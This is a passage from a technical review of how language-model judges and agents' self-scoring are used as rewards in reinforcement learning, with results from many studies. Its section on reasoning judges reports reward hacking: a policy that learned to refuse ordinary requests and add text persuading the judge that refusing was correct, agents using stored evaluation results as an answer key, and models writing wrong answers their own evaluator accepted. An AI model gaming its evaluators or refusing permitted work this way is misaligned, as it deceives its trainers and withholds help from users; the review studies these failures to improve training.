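Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $z_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the attempt meets the criterion and 0 if not. Criteria for things the agent should avoid have negative weights. If the rubric also contained "burns the food" with a weight of −3, and the agent had burned the food, the reward would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

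### GenRM: training a language model to judge

The reward models of 2022 gave each response a number and no explanation. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, instead had a language model read two responses and write a token that names the better one. The probability $p$ of that token can still provide a numerical reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response's lead over a reference response is

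$$r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judge that prefers the response with probability 0.90, for example, gives it a lead of 2.2 points.

GenRM trains a language model as a judge, and it has several variants. In the simplest, the model learns to output the token that identifies the preferred response, without reasoning first. In the others, the model reasons before giving a verdict, and the trainer checks that verdict against a preference label. The trainer can then fine-tune the model on reasoning that led to correct verdicts, which is a form of rejection sampling, or use DPO to train it to prefer that reasoning over reasoning that led to incorrect ones.

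The table shows how often each version of Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the labels on new pairs from UltraFeedback, the dataset of 61,000 pairs that supplied the training examples:

| Judge | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Untrained, verdict only | 52.3% |
| Untrained, reasoning first | 67.8% |
| Fine-tuned on its own correct reasoning | 67.4% |
| DPO on correct and incorrect reasoning | 73.9% |
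| GenRM without reasoning, or an ordinary reward model | about 73–74% |

Reasoning made a large difference to the untrained judge, but a trained judge did just as well without it. According to the abstract, GenRM is 10–45% ahead of ordinary reward models on unfamiliar material, but only 2–6% ahead of an untrained language-model judge. Most of its advantage over ordinary reward models on that material therefore seems to come from using a language model as the judge. GenRM's scores also take a lot of compute, because each is a majority vote over 32 samples.

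Yao and colleagues' checklist marks generative reward models as label-free. Nobody has to label the agent's trajectories, but GenRM was trained on tens of thousands of preference labels. Only an untrained judge avoids those labels, and in this test it was about six points less accurate on familiar material. The checklist also marks generative reward models as not providing dense rewards, which reflects common practice more than a limit of the method. A judge can score single steps too, although it may then give credit to idle moves like the inventory check.

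### Rubrics move some of the judging to an earlier stage

Developers of open-weight models have used such judges for some time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that graded its own answers to open-ended questions. On RewardBench, a test of judging ability, a majority vote over six judgements raised the model's accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%.

Recent projects often split the judgement into separate criteria, listed in a rubric. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a research agent that searches for sources and cites them in a long answer. A judge scores the answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. Concrete criteria should reduce the effect of a judge's general biases, such as favouring long answers, and make scores from different runs easier to compare.

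A person or a model still has to write the judge's criteria. In *RankBuffer* (2026), the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes three to five criteria for each question before training begins, with weights from 1 to 5. It receives seven earlier responses ordered from best to worst, so the rubric reflects a ranking from another source. The rubrics stay fixed, so they can't penalise a fault that first appears during training. *DR Tulu* uses rubrics that change during training.

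### How accurate are judges of agents?

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests language-model judges on 931 attempts by four agents at phone tasks in 59 apps. People marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and agreed with one another 88.4% of the time before discussing the difficult cases. Six judging methods, each run with five models, matched the final labels on 76% to 91% of attempts.

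The highest accuracy, 90.9%, came from a simple method in which Gemini 3 Flash judged each attempt from the task, the agent's actions and 48 screenshots spread across the attempt. With GPT-5-mini, the same method scored 90.8%, while a more elaborate one that split the task into subgoals scored 78.1% and used over five times as many tokens. Showing the judge only the final screenshot lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 7.0 points, depending on the model.

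Different models also made different kinds of mistakes. Wang and colleagues looked at attempts that at least four out of five judging methods had misjudged. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, there were 48 such attempts, and 30 of them were successes marked as failures, often because the last screenshot no longer showed the completed work. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, there were 78, and in 71 of them the judges had accepted a failed attempt. In some of these the agent had finished only part of the task, and in others it had ignored a condition, for example by choosing a parking lot that wasn't the nearest.

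Two projects checked a judge against human judgments before using it for training. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (Beechey, Yuen and colleagues, 2026) tested its judge on 296 human-labelled attempts at phone tasks, and the judge was right on 90% of the English ones and 89% of the Chinese ones. Wu and colleagues' judge, GPT-4o, agreed with people on 94.37% of 700 answers from an assistant that handles queries about topics such as weather, flights and sports.

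Figures like these can be too high. Beechey and colleagues compared several prompts and reported the accuracy of the best one, apparently on the same attempts they used to choose it. The overestimate can be large. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the judge reached 80% agreement with people on the 15 directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 code repositories.

How reliable a judge's rewards are also depends on how often the agent succeeds. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of successes and 90% of failures, and the agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts. The judge passes nine of the 10 successes and nine of the 90 failures, so half of the rewards go to failures. In Wang and colleagues' collection, 53% of attempts succeeded, which is a much easier mix for a judge than an agent produces early in training on hard tasks.

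### Training on judged outcomes

Wang and colleagues also used judges for training. They ran GRPO four times from the same starting model, UI-TARS-7B, and changed only the source of the reward. The training tasks were the easier ones in AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks with built-in checking programs. In the table, "precision" is the share of passed attempts that had actually succeeded, and "recall" is the share of successful attempts that passed, both according to human labels.

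| Source of reward | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Agent's success, easier tasks | Agent's success, all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking program | 94.6% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 86.9% | 93.6% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 75.6% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 80.2% | 93.6% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

Better judges produced better agents, but on the easier tasks even the best judge's agent scored nine points below the agent trained on the checking program's rewards. This gap may be somewhat exaggerated because the program also graded all four agents at the end, so the agent trained on its rewards could have benefited from learning its quirks. The program was imperfect, failing about 13% of the attempts that people considered successful.

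In the other two projects, no separate program could check the results. Beechey and colleagues trained an agent on eight tasks using their judge's verdicts. Its success rate rose steadily, but the same judge seems to have determined that rate. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with judged rewards. It answered 46.1% of new queries correctly with GRPO and 52.0% with PORTool, which branches several attempts from a shared beginning to compare alternative steps. GPT-4o provided the rewards and did most of the final grading. In such tests, part of an agent's improvement could come from learning to satisfy the judge.

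### A false pass can do more harm than a false fail

When all eight attempts in a GRPO group fail a hard task, a perfect judge gives them all zero, and the group has no effect. If the judge passes one of them by mistake, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so the agent learns to imitate a failed attempt.

If one of the eight attempts succeeds but the judge marks it as a failure, all the rewards are again zero, so the agent misses a chance to learn but doesn't learn anything false. Wrongly failing an attempt becomes the more harmful error once the agent succeeds nearly every time. If all eight attempts succeed and the judge fails one, that attempt gets −2.65.

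False passes are also more worrying than false fails because training can amplify them. If the judge reliably passes some kind of failure, the reward makes that failure more common, and the agent then earns still more reward from it. A false fail makes the misjudged behaviour rarer, so the judge has fewer chances to repeat the error, although the agent can still lose a good method this way.

The experimental evidence is thin. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate judges, but GPT-5.2 gave fewer false passes, and the agent trained with it scored 2.7 points higher on the easier tasks. That difference is between the best points in each training run. At the end of training, the two agents tied on the full set of tasks, and Wang and colleagues call the comparison only suggestive. GPT-5-mini gave more false passes than GPT-5.2 but produced a better agent, probably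 because it recognised many more of the real successes.

### Tied scores leave GRPO nothing to learn from

GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of attempts, so an accurate judge can still be of little use for training. If the judge passes every attempt in a group, the agent learns nothing from that group, even if some attempts were much better than others.

Ties also hide differences in groups with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues give the example of eight responses with rewards of 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0. Fifteen of the 28 possible pairs are tied. The six responses with 0.8 all get an advantage of +0.47, so the update can't favour the best of them.

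Zhang and colleagues tested whether finer scores help by training small models with GRPO to answer open-ended medical and scientific questions. A judge marked each rubric criterion either true/false or from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 scale produced fewer ties in all eight settings. It led to better answers in 10 of 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight that used the stronger of two judges, though most of the gains were small.

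In all four of its settings, the stronger judge agreed with a majority vote of three larger models less often when it used the scale than when it gave true-or-false verdicts. A slightly less accurate judge can therefore be better for training if it distinguishes between more of the attempts. This must have a limit, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If eight equally good attempts get scores between 0.79 and 0.81 by chance, the resulting advantages are as large as if the differences were real.

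Having the judge give its verdict before its explanation led to the best policy in 12 of 16 settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge explains first, a mistake in the explanation can carry over into the verdict.

Another way to avoid ties is to ask the judge which attempt is better. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, tested this on LunarLander, a simulation in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it on a pad. Two Gemini models read text descriptions of each attempt. When they scored attempts from 0 to 10, about half of the pairs were tied, and the scores put pairs in the right order 55–57% of the time, counting a tie as half right. When they ranked a whole group at once, accuracy rose to 64–66%.

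Some of the remaining errors may have come from the written goal rather than the judges. The judges' rankings often differed from the simulation's reward on whether an attempt that ran out of time was worse than a landing. In 76% of those timeouts, the spacecraft was already standing still on both legs but earned no landing bonus because its engines were still firing slightly. The written goal didn't mention the engines.

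### A longer test of judges under training

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of attempts says little about how it will hold up once a policy is trying to raise its scores. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, set up a controlled test of this, with models that answer single prompts instead of acting as agents:

1. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the "gold-standard" judge and scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9.
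2. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. Some gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, after copying the gold judge's reasoning and then practising with GRPO.
3. Three other models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained against these smaller judges for up to 1,200 updates.
4. The gold judge, which had played no direct part in that training, scored their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

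Both judges should give a policy higher scores if it really improves, but only the small judge's scores should keep rising if the policy exploits that judge's mistakes. The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 100 when agreement is perfect.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the trained policies |
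|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | fell late in training |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | low by the end |
| 8B, reasoning learned by GRPO alone | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge, then GRPO | 85.9 | rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge, then GRPO | 89.3 | rose to a high level |

The judges' agreement with the gold judge didn't predict how well training would go. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement in the table and still failed, while the 4B reasoning judge had the lowest and seemed to succeed. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed reward hacking, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it. Judges trained on longer reasoning from the gold judge produced stronger policies than those trained on shorter reasoning.

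Liu and colleagues then read the successful policies' outputs. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained against the 4B reasoning judge was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. It did this in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The gold judge's high scores were therefore wrong too. The researchers had already written rules against manipulation into the judge's prompt, and several attempts to strengthen them didn't solve the problem.

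The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the experiment. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 rated this policy's answers above those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. That score placed the policy, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, above Gemini 2.5. A similar policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored close to OpenAI's o3 on both parts of the benchmark.

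One plausible explanation is that the small reasoning judges learned the gold judge's errors along with its reasoning, so both overrated the same outputs. The judges without reasoning probably made different errors, which the gold judge could detect. If so, checking a training judge against a stronger judge that makes similar errors can make reward hacking look like progress.

Agents have more ways to game a judge because they can take actions. In early test runs for *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, agents had access to files containing earlier evaluation results, and some used them as an answer key. In another case, a program that rewrote an agent's instructions to raise its score added a standard preamble full of the judge's favoured terms to every explanation, without improving the content. The same thing can happen with a learned step scorer. The score of Choudhury's ALFWorld agent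 kept rising while its real success rate fell.

### A 98% success rate before training, then nothing but crashes

Yu's LunarLander experiment failed differently, without anyone deceiving the judge. The agent was a small neural network with no language ability, and the judge was a language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The spacecraft had to land on the left half of the pad, an extra requirement that the simulation's own reward ignored. Every 20 steps, the judge ranked descriptions of the attempts still in progress, and these rankings were the only training signal.

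Yu tested the judge before training. Given one landing on the left and one on the right, it picked the left one in 98% of pairs. In all five training runs, the spacecraft crashed on every attempt.

The test had covered a choice that the judge would almost never face at the start of training. An untrained agent can't land, so nearly every early comparison was between two crashes. The first version of the descriptions left out the spacecraft's speed and whether its legs had touched the ground, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact, and the agent couldn't learn which crashes were closer to a landing.

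Yu added the missing details and trained five new agents. This time, 99% of the attempts that didn't crash ended on the left, compared with 52% for agents trained on the simulation's own reward. From the judge's comparisons, the new agents had learned a requirement that was stated only in words. But only 27% of their attempts ended in a landing, versus 92% when perfectly accurate comparisons replaced the judge's.

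| Comparison between two crashes | Judge's accuracy, first descriptions | Judge's accuracy, fuller descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly different | 74% | 78% |
| Nearly equal | 53% | 53% |

The improvement in accuracy was small compared with the change in the agents' behaviour, so it may not fully explain that change. Yu attributes the remaining gap in landings to the nearly equal crashes, where the judge's accuracy was still close to chance.

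A separate simulation in the same paper shows that the type of error can matter more than the number of errors. With correct comparisons, agents earned an average of 262 points in LunarLander. Reversing a quarter of the comparisons at random cut the average to 70. When about the same number of errors fell mainly on comparisons between similar attempts, the agents still earned 258. A judge may therefore be good enough if it confuses only similar attempts, but occasional errors on obvious cases can ruin training.

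### Matching the defence to the failure

A judge that works on one kind of attempt can fail when the agent's behaviour changes. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how WebRL, a method for training web agents, trains its reward model on the current agent's attempts, so the training data includes new mistakes as they become common. This still requires a way to verify which new attempts succeeded, and the verified outcomes could also be used to correct the judge's scores. The LunarLander failure suggests a simpler precaution: testing the judge on pairs of typical failures by the untrained agent.

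Voting is a defence against false passes. ZeroGUI, another method in Hu and colleagues' survey, asks the judge about the same screenshots several times and passes the attempt only if every answer agrees. Stricter voting costs some real successes. When Wang and colleagues combined their six judging methods using GPT-5-mini, they got these results:

| Votes needed to pass | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
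| 3 of 6 | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| 5 of 6 | 95.1% | 67.4% |

The stricter rule looks more attractive for an agent that rarely succeeds. If the judges made errors at the same rates for an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts, 53% of the attempts that passed with three votes would be failures, compared with 34% with five votes. But voting can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. In 17 of the failed attempts, most of the methods gave a false pass with both GPT-5-mini and Qwen.

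Some false passes happen because the screen looks right, as when an agent may have opened the correct page without saving the change. ProRe has a second model check the live environment. If an agent claims to have set an alarm, for example, the second model could open the clock app and look. This gives the judge evidence that the agent didn't choose. SmartSnap has the agent collect screenshots as proof of its success, which reduces the compute needed for judging but gives the agent some control over what the judge sees.

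Fixed rules can limit how much reward a persuasive answer earns. AgentTune, a software library described in *A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), caps the judge's score when an answer shares no words with the text the agent retrieved. The rule is crude because an answer can repeat the source's words and still get the facts wrong. Training can also produce the right vocabulary, as the preamble stuffed with a judge's favoured terms shows.

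PORTool gives rules a more limited role. A program checks whether each tool call has a valid format and runs without an error, and adds or subtracts at most 0.25. Wu and colleagues scale this adjustment so that it always counts for less than the judge's verdict on the final answer. The adjustment can't correct a false pass, but the scaling stops the agent from earning more for valid tool calls than for a right answer.

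## Can an agent score its own steps after the fact?

After an attempt, an agent can read the whole record and score each of its own steps, without a separate judge model or any expert's time. Scoring should be easier than acting because the record shows what followed each step. For example, once the agent has chopped a tomato, it can tell why it needed the knife. The risk is that the agent trains on its own scores, so training could reinforce any bias toward useless steps.

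Mutual Information Self-Evaluation (MISE), published by Yao and colleagues in April 2026, is meant to limit this risk. The agent marks each of its actions good or bad, and earns an extra reward when the share it marked good is close to its actual score.

### Three rewards from one attempt

After each attempt, the model is prompted again, this time as an observer of an agent preparing a meal. It is given every action and observation and told to label each action "Good" or "Bad", with no explanation. An action labeled "Good" gets a reward $r_P$ of +1, and one labeled "Bad" gets −1.

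The second reward, $r_E$, comes from the game. Yao and colleagues take the average of the game's scores $s_i$ from the current step $j$ to the last step $T$ and rescale it:

$$r_E(j)=-1+\frac{2}{T-j+1}\sum_{i=j}^{T}s_i$$

The third, $r_C$, is the calibration reward for the marks themselves. PPO then maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{r_E+r_P}{2}+r_C\Big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

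Suppose the agent finishes the cooking game in the usual five moves and marks all of them good except the inventory check:

| Move | Game's score | $r_E$ | $r_P$ | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| examine cookbook | 0 | −0.20 | +1 | +0.40 |
| check inventory | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.50 |
| take knife | 0 | +0.33 | +1 | +0.67 |
| chop tomato | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| prepare meal | 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

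Averaging over later steps makes the game's reward much less sparse, but the method is crude. Under $r_E$ alone, the idle inventory check gets more reward than reading the cookbook only because it came later. The agent correctly scores reading the cookbook higher.

### The calibration reward only looks at the total

Let $p_{\mathrm{real}}$ be the share of the available points that the agent won, and $p_{\mathrm{self}}$ the share of its actions that it marked good. The calibration reward is

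$$r_C=2\,\mathrm{clip}\big(1.2-2\,|p_{\mathrm{real}}-p_{\mathrm{self}}|,\,0,\,1\big)-1$$

In the example, the agent won every point and marked four of five actions as good. The gap is 0.2, so the clipped part is 0.8 and the reward is +0.6. If the agent had won no points and given the same marks, the gap would be 0.8 and the reward −1. The reward is +1 for any gap up to 0.1 and −1 for any gap of 0.6 or more.

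The formula doesn't depend on which actions the agent marked. If the agent swapped its marks for the inventory check and the knife, it would still earn +0.6, but the update would make it less likely to take the knife.

The reward could still improve the marks over many attempts. Inventory checks are probably more common in low-scoring attempts, so an agent that keeps marking them good will overstate its score. It can correct this by marking the checks bad, but marking any other move bad would correct it just as well.

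A more serious problem is that accurate marks can earn a lower reward than inaccurate ones. Suppose an attempt fails completely although three of its five moves were useful, which Fan and colleagues' human labels showed is normal. Marking those three moves good earns −1, while marking every move bad earns +1. In a success where half the moves were idle, accurate marks earn −0.6 and all-good marks earn +1. An agent that marked every move good after a success and bad after a failure would get the maximum reward each time, but its marks would add no information beyond the outcome. The cooking game's partial scores reduce this problem but don't remove it.

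The printed definition of $p_{\mathrm{self}}$ also has an error. It divides the sum of the +1 and −1 marks by the number of actions, so four good marks and one bad give 0.6 instead of 0.8. If every mark is bad, the result is −1, although the paper says the value lies between 0 and 1. Taken literally, the formula would penalise an agent for marking every action bad in a total failure and reward it for marking half of them good. Yao and colleagues presumably computed the rate of positive self-evaluations, which is how their appendix describes $p_{\mathrm{self}}$.

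### The agent that kept checking its inventory

Yao and colleagues added the calibration reward because uncalibrated marks went wrong in a specific way. They found that the model marked inventory checks good in 81% of cases. A check therefore earned an average of +0.62 from the marks, whatever it did for the meal, and training made checks more common:

| LLaMA3-8B | Inventory checks, as a share of all actions |
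|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.51% |
| PPO with uncalibrated self-scores | 24.28% |
| MISE | 14.34% |

Calibration removed a little under two-thirds of the increase. The calibrated agent still checked its inventory far more often than the untrained one, which is consistent with a reward that corrects the agent's overall tendency to overrate its actions but not its rating of any particular action. Without calibration, the agent eventually rated as many as 60% of its actions good while completing about 28% of the task.

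### Results in the cooking game

These are the completion rates on the test games for methods that start from LLaMA3-8B without walkthroughs. ReAct prompts the model to reason before it acts.

| Method | Completion rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.24% | none |
| ReAct | 17.80% | none |
| Online DPO | 20.09% | under 20 minutes |
| RFT | 22.32% | under 20 minutes |
| PPO | 24.48% | about 28 hours |
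| PPO with uncalibrated self-scores | 25.61% | not given |
| MISE | 28.90% | about 48 hours |

The dense self-scores alone added only about one point to PPO, and calibrating them added another 3.3. Yao and colleagues also trained Qwen2-7B and Gemma2-9B, and used ScienceWorld and WebShop as well as the cooking game. Leaving out Gemma in WebShop, where it never succeeded, MISE beat the uncalibrated version in all eight combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 6.4 points. The uncalibrated version beat PPO by less than two points in seven of the eight. The exception was LLaMA3-8B in ScienceWorld, where PPO scored 20.0%, well below the untrained model's 31.8%, and adding self-scores raised this to 33.7%.

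The comparison with RFT and DPO is uneven because RFT trained once on 1,781 actions from attempts that had scored points, and DPO on only 84 attempts, while PPO and MISE trained on new play over three passes through the games. RFT still achieved more than 40% of MISE's gain in less than a hundredth of the time. Several more rounds of RFT might have closed much of the remaining gap.

The content of the marks matters. When Yao and colleagues replaced them with random ones, the completion rate was 19.03%, lower than PPO without any marks. When they swapped the good and bad marks, the agent stopped producing usable commands and completed 0.24% of the task.

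They also labelled 764 actions from 44 attempts by hand and compared the agents' marks with their own. The untrained model agreed with them on 67.3% of actions, the agent with uncalibrated self-scores on 65.9%, the MISE agent on 72.3% and GPT-4o on 85.2%. So MISE improved the agent's judgement a little, but more than a quarter of its marks were still wrong.

The calibration reward may have helped as much by keeping the marks readable. Software could extract them for 35 of the 44 attempts before training, 38 after MISE and only 30 after uncalibrated training. The reward keeps training the model to produce marks, a skill it can lose when ordinary training covers only its actions.

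### Which of the claims hold up?

On the test cooking games, MISE scored 28.9%, well below GPT-4o's 51.1% and slightly below GPT-4o-mini's 31.6%. The trained LLaMA3-8B beat GPT-4o on the test set only in ScienceWorld, by 38.2% to 32.4%. The MISE paper's abstract describes the trained models as comparable to GPT-4o "on validation without expert supervision", but the validation set was the same 222 cooking games the agents trained on, so those scores measure performance on familiar games.

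The untrained model also did worse on the test games than on the validation games, and MISE's gain was nearly as large on the test games (11.7 points) as on the validation games (13.0). The trained agent's weaker results on the test games therefore don't mean it merely memorised its training games.

MISE also did best when Yao and colleagues started from a model that had imitated walkthroughs, finishing about three points ahead of ETO and four ahead of SFT alone. However, this version relied on expert walkthroughs and on GPT-4o, which rated the actions in them so that the model could learn to evaluate as well as act. MISE then trained on 222 games that ETO hadn't used. Yao and colleagues didn't test SFT with GPT-4o's ratings but without MISE, so it's unclear how much of the four-point gain came from the self-scores.

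The version of MISE without walkthroughs needs no expert, but it needs the environment's score for $r_E$ and to calibrate the marks. So an agent can't use MISE to learn a task that no program or judge can score.

The gains on WebShop were small, from 20.1% to 24.3% for LLaMA3-8B. Yao and colleagues suggest that WebShop attempts, at about five steps, are too short for step scores to help much. But other hindsight methods have since made large gains on WebShop, so task length is probably not the main reason.

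### Does hindsight minimise mutual information?

The method's name comes from a theoretical argument. Yao and colleagues imagine a proxy policy that chooses action $a$ knowing both the history $h$ and the rest of the attempt $f$:

$$\pi_P(a\mid h,f)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)}{Z(h,f)}\exp(r_P/\beta)$$

This is the reference policy with extra weight on the actions that hindsight marks good. Averaged over the futures, its divergence from the agent's real policy splits into two parts:

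$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_P(a\mid h,f)\,\|\,\pi(a\mid h)\big)=I(a;f\mid h)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_P(a\mid h)\,\|\,\pi(a\mid h)\big)$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the proxy's choice depends on knowing the future. Yao and colleagues argue that reducing it teaches the agent to choose as well as it would if it could see ahead. The last term pulls the agent toward the proxy's average preferences, including any bias in the marks, which is why they argue for calibration.

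The proof has a gap because it uses two different KL divergences. The appendix shows that maximising the marks under a KL penalty is equivalent to minimising $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_P)$, with the agent's policy first, but the formula with the mutual information starts from $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_P\|\pi)$, with the proxy first. If the agent takes the knife half the time and the proxy takes it 90% of the time, the first divergence is 0.51 and the second is 0.37. Minimising either one gives the same policy only if the agent can match the proxy exactly, which it can't do without knowing the future.

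A second gap is that the mutual information in the formula depends only on the proxy, so improving the agent's policy doesn't reduce it. Suppose the recipe is equally likely to need a knife or a pan, and the agent has to pick one before it reads the cookbook. The proxy always picks the right tool, and the mutual information is 0.69. The agent best matches the proxy's average by picking each tool half the time, which brings the last term to zero but leaves the mutual information at 0.69. Reading the cookbook first would help, but that changes the history, which the formula treats as fixed.

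The intuition is still reasonable, and the experimental results don't depend on the proof. The paper's claim to be the first formal foundation for self-rewarding with generated evaluations is harder to defend. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (January 2026) had already derived guarantees for models that learn from their own rewards. It also showed that when a model spreads its probability thinly over many responses, no algorithm can reliably improve it with a single round of self-rewarding.

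### Self-rewarding tends to work at first and then drift

Earlier self-rewarding models, which judged single answers, show why calibration is difficult. In *RLSR* (2025), a Qwen 2.5 model with 7 billion parameters judged its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. It improved by about 20% over the baseline, but this required a prompt that the researchers had revised repeatedly to reduce false passes. With other prompts, the reward the model gave itself diverged from the true reward, and it ended up performing badly. Revising the prompt this way requires some means of spotting false passes, so the method depends on ground truth before training starts.

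*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) rewarded a model for answers that matched its other answers to the same question, instead of using a verdict on each answer. At first this worked about as well as training on known correct answers. But a model can also become consistent by giving the same wrong answer every time, and long training risked a collapse in performance.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model well past the point where its accuracy stopped improving. Accuracy then fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that its own evaluation accepted. Showing the evaluator the true answer for 10% or even 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse.

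MISE checks its marks against the environment after every attempt. Nobody has shown that the 1% result carries over to agents, and a single answer is much easier to check than the separate steps of an attempt. If it did carry over, a trainer could check a small sample and let the agent judge the rest, which would matter most where checking takes a lot of resources.

### The judge has to be asked the right question

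Reinforcement learning has long used outcomes to assign credit to earlier actions, but Zhang notes in a survey that using a language model as the critic has no direct counterpart in classical methods. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) combines the two by having the model work out afterwards which actions mattered. It reports gains over GRPO of 7.7% in WebShop and 13.8% in ALFWorld.

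In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what hindsight contributes. Their judge was JEV, a commercial "decision model" that answers a question with a probability and writes no text. JEV was frozen and separate from the agent, so this wasn't self-evaluation, but the experiment isolates two choices that also arise when an agent evaluates itself. The first is whether to give the judge only the steps up to the action or the whole attempt. The second is whether to ask it if the task will succeed or if the action helped.

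The trainer subtracted the average score in the group from each action's score, halved the result and added it to the GRPO advantage. These are the success rates of Qwen2.5-1.5B after training:

| What the judge sees | What it has to answer | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge (GRPO) | – | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Steps so far | Will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Steps so far | Did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
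| Whole attempt | Will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole attempt | Did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The GRPO scores come from an earlier paper, so the comparisons among the four judged versions are more reliable than the gains over GRPO. In ALFWorld, showing the judge the whole attempt improved results only when the question was whether the action helped. A judge that can see how the attempt ended gives nearly the same answer to "will it succeed?" at every step. On that question, JEV's scores averaged 0.63 for actions that completed a subgoal and 0.58 for actions that changed nothing. On whether the action helped, they averaged 0.66 and 0.30.

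MISE prompts the agent to judge each action's strategic value, which is close to the better question. But its calibration reward pushes the share of actions marked good toward the final score. In clear successes and failures, this favors giving nearly all actions the same mark, which was the least useful kind of answer in ALFWorld.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows what hindsight can add. An agent has to put a heated mug in a cabinet, but it puts the mug there cold, then takes it out to heat it. When given only the steps so far, JEV scored the premature placement 0.79 and opening the microwave 0.20. When given the whole attempt, it scored them 0.60 and 0.76. It scored a pointless second look around the room about 0.24 either way, since the earlier steps were enough to show that the look was a needless repeat.

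JEV made the same mistake when it acted, often putting objects down before heating or cleaning them, and completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks. The agent trained on its scores completed nearly twice as many. A model may therefore be able to judge its own steps usefully while still poor at the task, which is the assumption behind all self-evaluation. Scoring every action cost $22 to $30 per training run.

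### Giving the marks less power

In MISE, changing a mark from bad to good raises a step's reward by a full point, so the agent soon learns any bias in the marks. *StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent's self-judgement a much smaller effect on reward. The agent writes a short plan before it starts. Afterwards, it lists the steps that neither followed the plan nor contributed to success, and each listed step loses 0.1. The self-judgement never adds reward, so an agent biased towards inventory checks would fail to penalise them but wouldn't reward itself for making more.

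Xue and colleagues don't reward or calibrate the agent's self-judgements. Self-judgement on its own raised a 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 79.0% to 81.9% in ALFWorld and from 64.0% to 66.7% in WebShop. The ALFWorld gain is within the variation between evaluations. When the agent also tried a wider range of plans, adding self-judgement raised success from 64.6% to 73.4% in WebShop, but only from 87.9% to 88.6% in ALFWorld. The extra computing time was negligible because the agent judges a whole attempt at once.

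*TRIAGE* (2026) changes the marks themselves. A separate judge reads up to five steps on either side of an action, without being told the outcome, and puts the action in one of four classes:

| Class | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive progress | taking the object the task asks for | +1 |
| Useful exploration | opening a container for the first time | +0.5 |
| Harmless, no progress | an empty walk between rooms | −0.1 |
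| Regression | a wrong purchase, or repeating a check that can't reveal anything new | −0.5 |

The first inventory check can then count as exploration and the fifth as regression, because the class depends on what the agent already knew. In ALFWorld and WebShop, training adds 20% of this score to the GRPO advantage. This is a slight correction when outcomes differ. If only one of four attempts succeeds, a useless check in that attempt gets an advantage of 1.63 instead of 1.73, before the trainer rescales the batch. When every attempt in the group succeeds, GRPO's own advantage is zero, so the only signal comes from the classes.

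The results depended heavily on whether the judge reasoned before answering. These are success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 79.6% | 70.1% |
| TRIAGE, 8B judge without reasoning | 76.8% | 65.4% |
| Same scheme with one progress score, 8B reasoning judge | 84.8% | 72.1% |
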